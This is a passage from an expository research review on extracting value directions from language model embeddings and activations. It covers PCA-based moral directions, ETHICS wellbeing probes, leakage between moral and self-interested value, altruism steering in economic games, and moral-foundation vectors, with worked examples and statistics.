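The first part is the squared error of the predictions, and the second penalizes long weight vectors. The ratings usually come from people but can also be utilities fitted to a model's own choices. If the only ratings are 1 and −1, the solution points in the same direction as a linear discriminant. For the four unbalanced anchors, w = (0.5, 0) with b = 0 predicts every rating exactly, so there is no leak.

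This method assumes that ratings rise in proportion to distance along one direction. It also needs many rated sentences. An embedding from text-embedding-ada-002 has 1,536 coordinates, so with only 200 rated sentences, infinitely many directions will generally predict every rating perfectly, even if the ratings are random numbers. The penalty λ selects one direction, but we can only tell whether it predicts well by testing it on ratings that weren't used in the fit.

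Reblitz-Richardson faced this problem with 64 training texts for each kind of moral content and 2,049 parameters to fit. To check whether the direction depended too heavily on a few pairs, Reblitz-Richardson refit it on 200 new samples drawn from the training pairs, each with some pairs repeated and others missing. The original direction counted as stable if its average cosine with the new ones was above 0.8.

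People can also compare texts instead of rating them. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, chose comparisons because a coarse numerical scale would not distinguish between scenarios that are nearly equally good. They trained models on these comparisons with the loss that developers use to train reward models.

### The direction of greatest variation

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without labels. The first principal component is the unit vector along which the projections of a set of text embeddings have the largest variance. The second is the direction of largest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. PCA does not determine which end of a component is good, so a researcher needs at least one labelled text to set the sign.

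The method assumes that value is the main way in which the texts differ. For the unbalanced anchors, the first component is about (0.85, 0.53), which tilts even further towards topic than δ does. The results from the same four anchors are:

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Lottery | Wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Good and bad texts | The groups differ only in value | 1.79 | 0 |
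| Linear discriminant, λ = 0.25 | Good and bad texts, enough to estimate Σ | New texts vary in the same ways | 1.19 | −0.80 |
| Regression | Texts with ratings | Ratings rise evenly along one direction | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| First principal component | Texts, and one label for the sign | Value varies more than anything else | 1.90 | 0.20 |

(For regression, the scores are projections onto the unit vector, as for the other methods.)

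PCA can also fail when the anchors are perfectly balanced. If the good anchors are at (2, −1) and (2, 5) and the bad ones are at (−2, −1) and (−2, 5), the difference in means is still (4, 0). But the second coordinate now has a variance of 9 and the first only 4, so the first principal component captures only topic, and the lottery and the wallet both score 2.

### The "moral direction"

PCA produced the best-known early results. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Schramowski, Turan and colleagues put verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?" They embedded the questions with a version of BERT trained to produce sentence vectors, then averaged each verb's embeddings over several wordings of the question. The first principal component of these averages accounted for 25.64% of the variance, and they called it the moral direction.

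To compare it with human judgement, they asked 29 students and 234 online workers to answer yes or no to 117 questions of this kind. The share of people who said yes had a correlation of 0.78 with the model's scores among the students and 0.79 among the workers. Some phrases show where the direction did well and badly, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Phrase | Moral direction | Students | Online workers |
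|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

The difference between the scores for killing people and killing time is impressive, because a score based on the verb alone could not produce it. But helping old people scored barely better than neutral along the same direction, and eating meat scored about as badly as stealing.

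The result also depended on human judgement, even though the method used no labels. Value was the main source of variation because Schramowski and colleagues had picked verbs that were clearly positive, neutral or negative according to earlier work. With randomly chosen verbs, the first component explained only 14.73% of the variance on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best.

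The choice of embedding also mattered. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, repeated the procedure in five languages. When they averaged the token vectors of ordinary language models, the scores from the multilingual model XLM-R had a correlation of −0.30 with human answers to the English questions. After they trained XLM-R to produce sentence embeddings, the correlation rose to 0.86.

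Despite a correlation of 0.86 on short questions about single actions, the method made some strange errors on lines from film subtitles, where single words often decided the score. Both English models gave "Traitors like you!" a positive score, probably because of "like you". XLM-R gave the German for "pure poison" a score of 0.65, perhaps because the German word for poison, "Gift", looks like the English word "gift".

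### One component and human wellbeing

Freire and colleagues studied short scenarios instead of single actions, and hedonic instead of moral value. They used the Utilitarianism task from ETHICS, a benchmark built by Hendrycks and colleagues. Crowdworkers wrote pairs of scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant they would be for the person involved, from the point of view of a typical American. Other workers ranked them again, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped the scenarios on which people substantially disagreed. The task is to pick the more pleasant scenario in each pair, so random guessing is right half the time. In one pair, somebody buys a toothbrush, and the bristles either feel soft or hurt the person's gums.

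Freire and colleagues embedded each scenario, rescaled the coordinates to equal variance and computed the principal components. For each pair, they subtracted one scenario's projection from the other's and used logistic regression on the difference to predict which scenario was more pleasant. With one component, the regression mainly determines which end of that component is pleasant. This setup still gave text-embedding-ada-002 an accuracy of 73.9%, almost as high as that of BERT-large, which Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned on the task's training pairs.

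There are reasons to be careful with this surprising result. It was one of the best from a search over 14 embedding models, five ways of wording the input and two ways of comparing scenarios. The first component's average accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 63.2%, depending on the model family and comparison method. BERT-large was also a modest baseline. On the same test, Hendrycks and colleagues got 67.9% by averaging word vectors and 81.9% with ALBERT-xxlarge, another fine-tuned model of the time.

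Using more components raised accuracy a lot. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023), an earlier account of the project, reported that accuracy levelled off at 10 to 50 components. In the later paper, 300 components gave average accuracies of 73.1% to 79.6%, and the best model reached 81.84%, level with ALBERT-xxlarge.

It would be a mistake to conclude from this that wellbeing needs 50 directions. If u₁ to u₅₀ are the components and c₁ to c₅₀ the weights that the regression gives them, then

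c₁(u₁·h) + … + c₅₀(u₅₀·h) = (c₁u₁ + … + c₅₀u₅₀)·h

The right-hand side is a projection onto one direction, multiplied by a constant. With more components, the labels can be used to fit a direction that differs from the first component, so the method becomes a form of regression. The gain shows that wellbeing did not exactly match the main source of variation, even in texts that people had written to differ in wellbeing. In the DeBERTa family, larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones with one component, but accuracy with 300 components never fell as model size increased.

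Later work has raised the accuracy but also cast doubt on what such probes learn. Freire and colleagues cite a result of 88% on ETHICS from simply prompting GPT-4. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on ETHICS in six models with up to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe for the Utilitarianism task reached about 84%. When they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions before and after were only weakly correlated, so the probes had apparently learned, in part, the benchmark's typical phrasing. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate.

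### Knowing what people value and valuing it

When Freire and colleagues described their early results in a forum post, some commenters doubted that the results had much to do with human values. One objection was that ETHICS consists of simple questions with simplistic answers, and that a direction for pleasantness is about as relevant to making AI safe as a direction for how much something resembles a chair. A more basic objection was that a very capable AI would understand human wishes at least as well as people do, and that the hard part is making it care about them.

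One author replied that they preferred to measure what models know rather than settle it by philosophical argument, and that the largest models generally knew the most. The author left open whether this knowledge is robust, particularly whether it is robust enough to be a target for optimization, and did not address the point about caring.

The commenters were right that the result is no evidence that text-embedding-ada-002 cares about anything. A historian can rank sins by how grave a medieval monk would have thought them without sharing the monk's beliefs. The model also never makes a choice that could reveal a preference, because it only turns text into vectors.

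But in the value-as-semantics proposal, a planner would use the scores to choose among outcomes, and the planner's design would supply the commitment, so the value function doesn't have to care about anything. The important question is then whether the scores are robustly accurate. A first component with 73.9% accuracy gets about one pair in four wrong. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of thousands of outcomes will also tend to pick one whose score is mistakenly high, so errors that hardly affect average accuracy could determine what it does.

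### Testing a direction

First, a direction should predict ratings it was not fitted to, preferably for texts from a different source. Hendrycks and colleagues made a harder version of their test by removing pairs that are easy for models. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 74.6% on the ordinary test to 49.1% on the harder one, no better than guessing, and ALBERT-xxlarge's fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. The 73.9% for the first component comes from the ordinary test, so it may partly reflect the same easy pairs.

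A value direction should also be unrelated to other attributes, such as how probable a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to predict the probability of a text, with no information about truth. It accurately separated true statements from false ones about the meanings of Spanish words, because probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. It did worse than chance on datasets where improbable statements tended to be true. A value direction could likewise look accurate if the pleasant events in the test sentences are also the more common ones, so the test needs some common unpleasant events and some rare pleasant ones.

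Reblitz-Richardson used a broader control, a set of directions for non-moral concepts built in the same way as the moral ones. The moral directions had an average cosine of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for the non-moral ones. Contrasting a topic with neutral text therefore can't alone explain why the moral directions resemble one another, but they may share emotional intensity rather than morality. Testing this would require emotional texts with no moral content, such as a description of a frightening storm. Cho and colleagues also checked their moral direction against human ratings and unrelated attributes before using it to study other kinds of value.

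Rewording a sentence should leave its score roughly unchanged, but Xu and colleagues' results show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee this. Hendrycks and colleagues found similar problems in a RoBERTa-large model they had trained to score pleasantness. The model gave "My cup is half full" 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" −1.7. It scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 but winning $101,101 at 11.5, and it scored the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident. A test using pairs with an obvious winner would miss most of these errors, which matter if the scores are supposed to represent amounts.

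Negation is a harder test than it looks. Suppose the word "not" simply added a fixed vector n to the embedding of any sentence. The new score would be

w·(h + n) = w·h + w·n

so "not" would shift every score by the same amount. If it made "I did not win" worse than "I won", it would also make "I did not lose my wallet" worse than "I lost my wallet". To get both right, the embedding has to combine "not" with the rest of the sentence, and no choice of w can make up for an embedding that fails to do so. Hämmerl and colleagues had to delete "not" and "never" from two items of a moral questionnaire and reverse the signs by hand.

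Even if a model handles negation, the anchors may not reveal it. Marks and Tegmark found that, in one layer of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, while the negated versions separated along another, nearly perpendicular direction. They suggest that a second feature, such as how closely a city and a country are associated, correlates with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Probes trained on both kinds of statements generalized better, mainly to other negated statements. The equivalent for value would be to include "I did not lose my keys" among the good anchors and "I did not find my keys" among the bad ones.

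Finally, a direction's scores have to reflect context. Schramowski and colleagues tested theirs on 966 pairs of statements that differ by a few words or an added reason, such as shooting at a paper target or at a person. The direction scored the right statement higher 84% of the time. However, many such pairs can be judged correctly from a single word. "I lost my fear of flying" is a better test than "I lost my wallet", because a score based only on the word "lost" would be wrong for the first sentence.

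## Whether moral and self-interested value are separate

Moral value is how right or wrong an action is, and self-interested or hedonic value is how good or bad an event is for the person it happens to. Winning the lottery is good for the winner and losing a wallet is bad for its owner, but neither is morally right or wrong. Both kinds fall under the first sense of value, the goodness of what a text describes.

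If an assistant checked its plans for wrongdoing using a value direction that mixed moral and self-interested value, it could approve a fraud because the profit made up for the dishonesty. It could also rate a burglary victim as slightly guilty because the victim suffered a loss. Such errors would matter most when doing right conflicts with self-interest, as when someone returns money they could have kept.

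### The 2023 test

Leshinskaya and Chakroff tested whether GPT-3.5 embeddings distinguish moral from self-interested value, as their value-as-semantics proposal requires. They extracted a moral and a hedonic value for each text and compared both with a control attribute unrelated to value. Each kind of value was separable from the control, but the two were "deeply entangled" with each other. For example, "winning the lottery" got a high moral value, and "losing my wallet" got a low one.

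The paper's abstract does not report correlations, list the test sentences or name the control attribute, so the size of the effect is unclear. The control result still makes it less likely that the method gives similar scores for any two attributes.

The abstract also calls winning the lottery a selfish act, which is odd because winning is something that happens to a person. A person asked to rate how moral it is might answer "zero" or say that the question makes no sense. A projection still gives every text a number, and that number is high or low only in comparison with the numbers for other texts. A test therefore needs neutral sentences for comparison, such as one about taking the lift.

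### What a sound test needs

The texts need to pair both morally good and morally bad acts with personal gain in some cases and loss in others, so that a reader cannot tell from the act alone whether the person gained or lost. For example, a person who finds a stranger's wallet could return it and get a reward, return it and miss a train, keep it and buy a coat with the cash, or keep it and lose a job over it.

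People then have to rate each text for both kinds of value, because a writer's intentions don't guarantee that the two are independent. For example, returning a wallet can look less generous if there is a reward, and more generous if it means missing a train. Ideally, different people give the two ratings, so that one doesn't influence the other. Cho and colleagues, who compared moral value with grammar and price, used separate groups of raters. But their sentences would not work for this test, because in nearly all their good deeds the speaker gives up or risks something, such as a kidney, retirement savings or physical safety.

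Finally, the test needs a control attribute that people rate independently of both kinds of value, preferably a demanding one such as politeness.

### The arithmetic of leakage

Let m be a text's moral content and s the benefit to the person in it. Suppose that they are independent across the texts and that each has a variance of 1. A model gives each text a moral score M and a hedonic score H:

M = m + cs

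H = s + dm

Here c measures how much personal benefit leaks into the moral score, and d measures how much moral content leaks into the hedonic score. A perfect model has c = d = 0. The covariance of the two scores is c + d, and their variances are 1 + c² and 1 + d², so their correlation is

(c + d) / √((1 + c²)(1 + d²))

With c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, this is 0.8 / √(1.36 × 1.04) = 0.67. The same model would score individual texts as follows:

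| Text | m | s | Moral score M | Hedonic score H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I returned a stranger's wallet and got a reward | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| I won the lottery | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| I returned a stranger's wallet and missed my train | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| I kept a stranger's wallet and bought a coat | −1 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.8 |
| I lost my wallet | 0 | −1 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| I kept a stranger's wallet and lost my job over it | −1 | −1 | −1.6 | −1.2 |

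The hedonic scores are in a sensible order, but the moral scores are not. Winning the lottery has a higher moral score than an honest act that caused someone to miss a train, and losing one's own wallet has a lower moral score than keeping someone else's and spending the money.

A researcher can't tell from the correlation alone which way the leakage runs, because the correlation would also be 0.67 if c were 0.2 and d were 0.6, or if both were 0.39. To find c and d, the researcher has to regress each score on the human ratings for both kinds of value.

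Regression also deals with random error. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each score would lower the correlation from 0.67 to 0.36 without changing c and d. A less accurate model could therefore seem to separate the two kinds of value better if judged by the correlation.

Correlated texts are a bigger problem. If m and s have a correlation of ρ in the texts, even a perfect model's scores will have the same correlation. Suppose three quarters of the texts describe either a right act that pays off or a wrong act that backfires, with the rest split evenly between the other two combinations. Then ρ is 0.5, so a perfect model would look moderately entangled. The leaky model's correlation would rise to 0.87.

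A negative ρ can hide leakage altogether. At ρ = −0.71, the leaky model's two scores are uncorrelated. A researcher could easily produce such texts by writing mostly about noble sacrifices and profitable crimes.

The number of texts matters too. With 68 texts, two unrelated sets of scores have a correlation between −0.24 and 0.24 about 95% of the time. A study of that size can detect leakage as strong as in this example but could miss a c of 0.1.

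### Why an embedding might mix them

One explanation is that an embedding stores general goodness, or valence, along with the more specific kinds of value. Let a, b and u be perpendicular unit vectors for moral content, personal benefit and valence, and let a text's embedding be

h = pma + qsb + (m + s)u

where p and q are the strengths of the two specific parts. Take anchor texts that contrast right acts with wrong ones and are perfectly matched on personal benefit. The difference in their means points along pa + u. A text's score along that direction is

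(pa + u)·h = (p² + 1)m + s

Dividing by p² + 1 gives the earlier formula for M, with c = 1/(p² + 1). Similarly, d = 1/(q² + 1). If p² is 2/3 and q² is 4, then c is 0.6 and d is 0.2, as in the table. Matching the anchors therefore does not prevent leakage when the two kinds of value share a component, and the leakage is worse for the kind whose unshared part is weaker.

In this example, though, the embedding does contain a purely moral direction, a, because a score along it depends only on m. A regression of human moral ratings on embeddings could find this direction if it used texts in which moral and self-interested value vary independently. If a direction found this way also failed on new texts, that would be much better evidence that the embedding itself does not separate the two kinds of value linearly.

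There is some independent evidence that moral and self-interested value share a component. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* reports that people's ratings of words on many scales reduce to a few factors, the main one running from good to bad, and that language model embeddings have a similar structure. Schramowski and colleagues also found that the leading principal component in their analysis matched moral judgements, while Freire and colleagues found that theirs matched pleasantness. Both results would be expected if the two components mostly reflected general goodness, although the groups used different models and texts.

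The word-rating result also raises the possibility that people mix the two kinds of value themselves, though this can't explain much of the 2023 result. People may fall back on general goodness when they rate single words on abstract scales, but hardly anyone thinks it is wrong to lose a wallet. If people's own moral ratings had a c of 0.1, a model with a c of 0.6 would exceed human leakage by 0.5, not 0.6.

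Ambiguous words are another possible cause. "Good" means different things in "a good man" and "a good day", and "wretched" can describe someone unlucky or someone contemptible. Cho and colleagues suggest that the two uses of "good" lead models to learn overlapping representations, which could produce a shared component. If the researchers used "good" and "bad" as anchors, that would be a separate problem. Replacing them with "virtuous" and "wicked" for one direction, and "lucky" and "unlucky" for the other, would show how much of the leakage came from the anchors.

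The two scores could be correlated because the test sentences don't vary moral and self-interested value independently. That wouldn't explain why a lottery win gets a high moral score, because a perfect model would score it as neutral whatever the other sentences were. Poorly chosen anchors could explain the high score, for instance if the good deeds were also pleasant for the person doing them. Anchors can also cause the opposite error. Cho and colleagues' examples of good deeds include smuggling water into a war zone at the risk of being shot, so a direction fitted to them might give actions higher moral scores for being dangerous to the person doing them.

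A shared valence component seems to be the most likely main cause, since it predicts both of the errors in the abstract without assuming a mistake in the experiment. Flawed anchors are also possible, and the test's use of embeddings matters too. *The Pain Axis* (2026) fitted a direction for pain in language models' activations and compared scenarios in which the model is harmed with scenarios in which a user suffers. The average score was 1.03 higher for harm to the model. In four sets of embeddings, the difference was only 0.06, 0.30, 0.16 and −0.44. The paper attributes this to the embeddings responding mainly to wording, which is similar in the two kinds of scenario.

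The scenarios about harm to the model all addressed it as "you", which could have raised their scores. But friendly messages to the model, such as praise, averaged −0.03, compared with 0.43 for harm to the model and −0.35 for neutral texts, so being addressed does not explain the whole gap. A model that represents who is harmed has part of what it needs to separate wrongdoing from misfortune, and a test on GPT-3.5 embeddings might miss this.

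### Directions for altruism and selfishness

More recent studies of altruism, selfishness and human values address related questions, but none repeats the 2023 test on a newer model. Leshinskaya's later work did not repeat it either. *Virtue Semantics* (Smullen, Thirumaligai and Leshinskaya, 2025) measured how much models value some virtues over others, and the study with Cho did not include hedonic value.

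The studies of altruism look at what a model chooses, usually in games from experimental economics. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct play with 100 units. It gave away 49.1% on average when the prompt called it a generous decision maker, 22.1% when the prompt called it a selfish one, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. People give about 28%. Nearly all of the difference between the generous and selfish prompts came from the word "selfish", so the contrast is mainly between keeping most of the money and splitting it about evenly.

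To see what changed inside the model, they subtracted its activations for the selfish prompt from those for the generous one. They broke the difference down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. They kept 2,048 features that stood out consistently across nine versions of the prompts.

Next, they ran the generous prompt again but set some of the features to the values they had under the selfish prompt. Changing 328 features that were more active on reasoning benchmarks than on tests of sentiment, stereotypes and truthfulness lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Changing 328 randomly chosen features that fitted neither category lowered it by only 0.6 points.

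Features associated with strategic words, such as "split" or "zero", had a substantial effect on giving, while features associated with emotional words, such as "hate" or "fun", had little effect. If generosity in this model depended only on general valence, we would expect the emotional features to matter more. This is only modest evidence, because a feature that promotes the word "fun" may not represent how good an outcome is for anyone.

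Zhang and colleagues also combined features into a steering vector and applied it under a neutral prompt. Steering in the generous direction moved the model towards an equal split, and steering in the selfish direction moved it towards giving nothing. The effect carried over to other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money to another player, who may send some back. The average investment rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with generous steering and fell to 2.8% with selfish steering. The same vector hardly changed the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply make the model prefer larger numbers.

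However, the dictator game can't show whether moral and self-interested value are separate, because every unit the stranger gains is a unit the giver loses. If we treat giving as the moral content, then s = −m, and the two scores become

M = (1 − c)m

H = −(1 − d)m

Their correlation is −1 for any c and d below 1, so the leaky model from the table would have the same correlation as a perfect one.

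Zhang and colleagues also tried versions in which the stranger received either a quarter or four times the amount given. This is a step towards a crossed design because it changes the stranger's gain while keeping the giver's loss the same, but giving still never benefits the giver.

In some games, generosity can also benefit the player, which makes the motive harder to identify. In the trust game, a selfish player can gain by investing if the other player is honest. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse an offer, leaving both with nothing, so even a selfish player has a reason to offer a decent share. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) uses this game to study altruism and compares linear-probe steering, sparse-feature steering and ordinary persona prompts. If steering raises offers, it may have increased the model's generosity or its estimate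 of the chance that a low offer will be refused.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, found signs that altruism and selfishness might not be opposite ends of one direction. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 50 moral dilemmas, had Qwen 2.5-7B answer them with altruistic and non-altruistic instructions, and subtracted the average activations for the non-altruistic answers from those for the altruistic ones. Adding three times the resulting vector raised the model's giving in the dictator game from $15 to $55 out of $100. Subtracting the vector had weaker and less consistent effects, and subtracting more than twice the vector raised offers instead of lowering them.

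A single direction could still explain most of this. Without steering, the Qwen model gave only $15, so it had little room to become more selfish. Zhang and colleagues' Llama model started near an even split and moved both ways. The rise in offers under strong negative steering doesn't fit this explanation, but strong steering also made the answers less coherent. The comparison between the two models is also rough, because small changes in a prompt can significantly affect models' decisions in such games, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) warns.

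The vector may also capture altruistic language as much as altruism. In a game where the model had previously cost the other player $100, Sun and Zhang found that strong steering tripled another language model's altruism ratings of the answers but raised the amount offered by only 50%. They defined altruism as benefiting others, "often at a cost or risk to the speaker", so the vector mixes concern for others with personal sacrifice.

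Sun and Zhang fitted a separate vector to the model's predictions of how altruistic other players would be. This vector changed those predictions more than the vector for the model's own altruism did. The two vectors overlapped only partly, which suggests that the model's representation of altruism depends on who is being generous. A test of moral and hedonic value should therefore vary who acts and who benefits, rather than use only sentences that begin with "I".

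### Vectors for human values

Other researchers start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which lists ten broad goals, including hedonism, power, achievement and benevolence. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence, for example, is across from power and achievement.

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a vector for each of the ten values in several Qwen and Llama models. They collected the models' responses to real user queries, had GPT-4o-mini label whether each response expressed a given value, and took the difference in means. They built one set of vectors from ordinary responses and another from responses the models gave when instructed to prioritize a value.

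Steering with either kind of vector changed the models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, and the relationships among the vectors matched the correlations his theory predicts. Checking these relationships is useful because, as *Steering Geometry* (2026) points out, a vector can produce the intended behaviour through a shortcut without representing how a value relates to others.

*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025) instead fitted linear classifiers to texts with controlled contexts. The words most strongly associated with its hedonism vector in Llama-3-8B-Instruct included "indulge" and "treats", so the vector seems to capture something close to the ordinary meaning of hedonism.

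The opposition between values is harder to recover from text embeddings. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) applied a method called SQuID to embeddings of questionnaire items, and the results explained 55% of the variance in human data on how similar the values are. Earlier methods had struggled to produce negative correlations between values without extra training for the domain. A component shared by the embeddings could cause this problem, and it could reflect valence or the similar style of questionnaire items.

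*may research note*, a 2026 post on mapping the values of language models, describes vectors for 20 values from an earlier project on writing AI principles with public input. The vectors formed rough clusters that partly separated positive values from negative ones, a possible sign that they encode valence. Similar clusters appeared in several models.

But a vector for hedonism measures how much a text treats pleasure as a goal, not how pleasant the events in it are. "I have a terrible toothache" has very low hedonic value but expresses no view about whether pleasure matters. "I would never waste an afternoon on a massage" rejects hedonism while mentioning something most people enjoy. Schwartz's theory also predicts negative correlations between opposing values, because people who care a lot about power tend to care less about benevolence. In a crossed test of moral and hedonic value, the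 correlation should be zero, so a model could match Schwartz's circle of values perfectly and still rate winning the lottery as morally good.

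## One axis of good and bad, or several

If moral and self-interested value share a component in a model's vectors, other kinds of evaluation may share it too. A language model can judge whether a deal is fair, a headline is cheerful or a claim is correct. It might place all these judgements on one scale or have a separate direction for each. Value here means the goodness of what a text describes, the first sense of the term, but the main experiment supporting a single scale may measure something closer to agreement.

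### The two positions

The single-scale view has a precedent in neuroscience. Common-currency theory holds that the brain converts the value of very different rewards into one neural code, which lets it compare them directly. Someone choosing between a sandwich and a seat on an earlier train would use this code to weigh hunger against time. On the opposing view, a model has separate directions for fairness, pleasantness and other qualities, and a text's score on one is a poor predictor of its score on the others.

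The two views are hard to tell apart because a model with separate scales can still add them up into an overall score, and a weighted sum of projections is itself a projection onto one direction. A direction that predicts a model's overall verdicts is therefore not evidence that the model lacks separate scales. Nor does distinguishing between topics show that a model has separate scales, since it could tell a text about fairness from a text about loyalty while using the same good–bad direction for both.

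### The Valence-Assent Axis

The most direct evidence for a single scale comes from Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements of opinion on 40 topics, such as whether abortion should be legal. The model answered A for support or B for opposition in one version of the task, and rated its support from 0 to 9 in another. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and ran a principal component analysis on the activations for 134 of the statements, chosen so that the model supported about half.

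The first components from the two versions were most alike at layer 28 of 48, with a correlation of 0.761. At that layer, the first component explained 26.3% of the variance, and its scores correlated with the model's decisions at 0.892. No other component had a correlation above 0.3.

Lu and colleagues then compared this axis with two others. For the first, they had the model classify 80 words such as "gain" and "loss" as positive or negative, and took the first component of those activations. Scores on this valence axis correlated with scores on the original axis at 0.964. For the second, the model judged 100 claims about the order of letters in the alphabet as right or wrong, and the correlation was 0.995. The same axis seemed to measure both what is good and what the model accepts as true, so they named it the Valence-Assent Axis.

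Steering along the axis affected tasks that were not used to find it. Adding the axis made the model rate news headlines as more positive, and subtracting it made the ratings less positive. When the model had to pick one of two words without further instructions, steering moved it towards the positive word in pairs like "correct" and "incorrect" (a regression coefficient of 0.795). Steering had no detectable effect on neutral pairs like "apple" and "banana" (0.03).

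Steering also changed the model's reasoning. To defend the claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, the steered model wrote that "i" comes before "h". On a question about toads and frogs, it stressed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". In longer answers about debatable claims, such as whether aliens have visited Earth, it moved steadily from opposing the claim to supporting it as the steering increased. Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which came from four families and had 3 to 73 billion parameters.

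### Goodness or agreement

A simpler explanation is that the axis tracks the answer the model is about to give. The activation just before an A-or-B answer has to contain that answer in some form. The researchers also balanced the statements between support and opposition, so the answer varied about as much as it could. Principal component analysis would probably find this kind of axis even in a model with a dozen separate scales of value.

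The near-perfect correlations are also less impressive than they seem, because they compare scores, not directions. Lu and colleagues report in their supplement that the axes had correlations of only 0.556 for valence and 0.640 for truth. A correlation between the coordinates of two vectors is nearly the same as their cosine, so these axes are about 56 and 50 degrees apart. Across the eight models, the correlations ranged from 0.327 to 0.684 for valence and from 0.382 to 0.804 for truth.

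Scores along two directions can be highly correlated even when the directions are quite different. Suppose the activations lie at (5, e) before a positive answer and at (−5, e) before a negative one, where e is random with a variance of 1. The score along (1, 0) is then 5 or −5, and the score along (0.556, 0.831) is 2.78 or −2.78, plus 0.831e. The two directions have a cosine of 0.556, but if both answers are equally common, the scores have a correlation of 0.96. The same happens with any two directions that both separate the positive answers from the negative ones.

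In the alphabet task, the axis predicted the model's own answers better than the correct ones in seven of the eight models. Gemma-2 9B, for example, was right only 51% of the time. The axis perfectly separated the claims the model called "right" from those it called "wrong", but it scored a random true claim above a random false one in only about 71% of cases. "Assent" is therefore a better name than "truth" for this half of the axis.

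The axis encodes more than the letter A or the first option offered, so the simplest version of the objection is wrong. The 0-to-9 ratings gave a similar axis even though their prompt described opposition first, and steering also worked when the answers were M and N. The axis did not affect the choice between apples and bananas, which it would have done if it merely favoured whichever word came first.

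Agreement in a broader sense is harder to rule out, because in nearly all of these tasks the favourable answer (support, positive, right or yes) is also the affirmative one. A reversed question would separate the two, but none of the study's prompts uses one. If the prompt asked "Is this headline negative?", an axis for agreement would push the model towards "yes" and an axis for goodness would push it towards "no".

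The choice between two words is the best evidence that the axis represents goodness rather than agreement, since the task contains no claim to agree with. However, some of the positive words, such as "correct", also express agreement. The result for alien visits favours agreement, because the claim that aliens have come to Earth is not obviously good news. The axis is probably best understood as a direction for endorsement that overlaps with positive valence. This would explain why steering carries over between tasks, and the cosine of about 0.56 suggests only an overlap.

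### Directions for the foundations of morality

The evidence for several directions comes mostly from work on moral foundations theory. According to this theory, human moral judgement draws on separate concerns, called foundations, which are usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. It classes care and fairness as concerns that protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity as concerns that hold groups together. A competing theory reduces all moral judgement to perceived harm. Three studies from 2026 looked for a direction for each foundation in language models, but they contrasted different kinds of text, so their directions measure different things.

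Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 short scenes for each moral foundation, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a play. For each foundation, they took the average activation and subtracted the average for scenes that break a social convention without being immoral. They then scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

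Posts about a foundation tended to score higher than comparison posts for all five foundations in all seven models without instruction tuning, but the differences were small. In the median model, a random post about authority scored higher than a random comparison post only about 61% of the time, and a random post about loyalty did so about 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the layers where separation was greatest.

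Yu and colleagues conclude that models separate morality into several irreducible dimensions, but their own comparisons between foundations suggest fewer than five. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in every model, separated by at most 0.27 standard deviations. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models, and sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. The foundations look more like three groups (care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority) than the two that the theory predicts.

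Their steering results are stronger. Adding a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 cases, the rise was nearly proportional to the amount added. Steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, built directions that run from bad to good. They wrote pairs of sentences in English and Chinese with the same opening and different endings. In one pair, set at an animal shelter, the narrator shows either compassion by volunteering or apathy by ignoring the animals. For each of five foundations, they subtracted the average activation for vices from the average for virtues.

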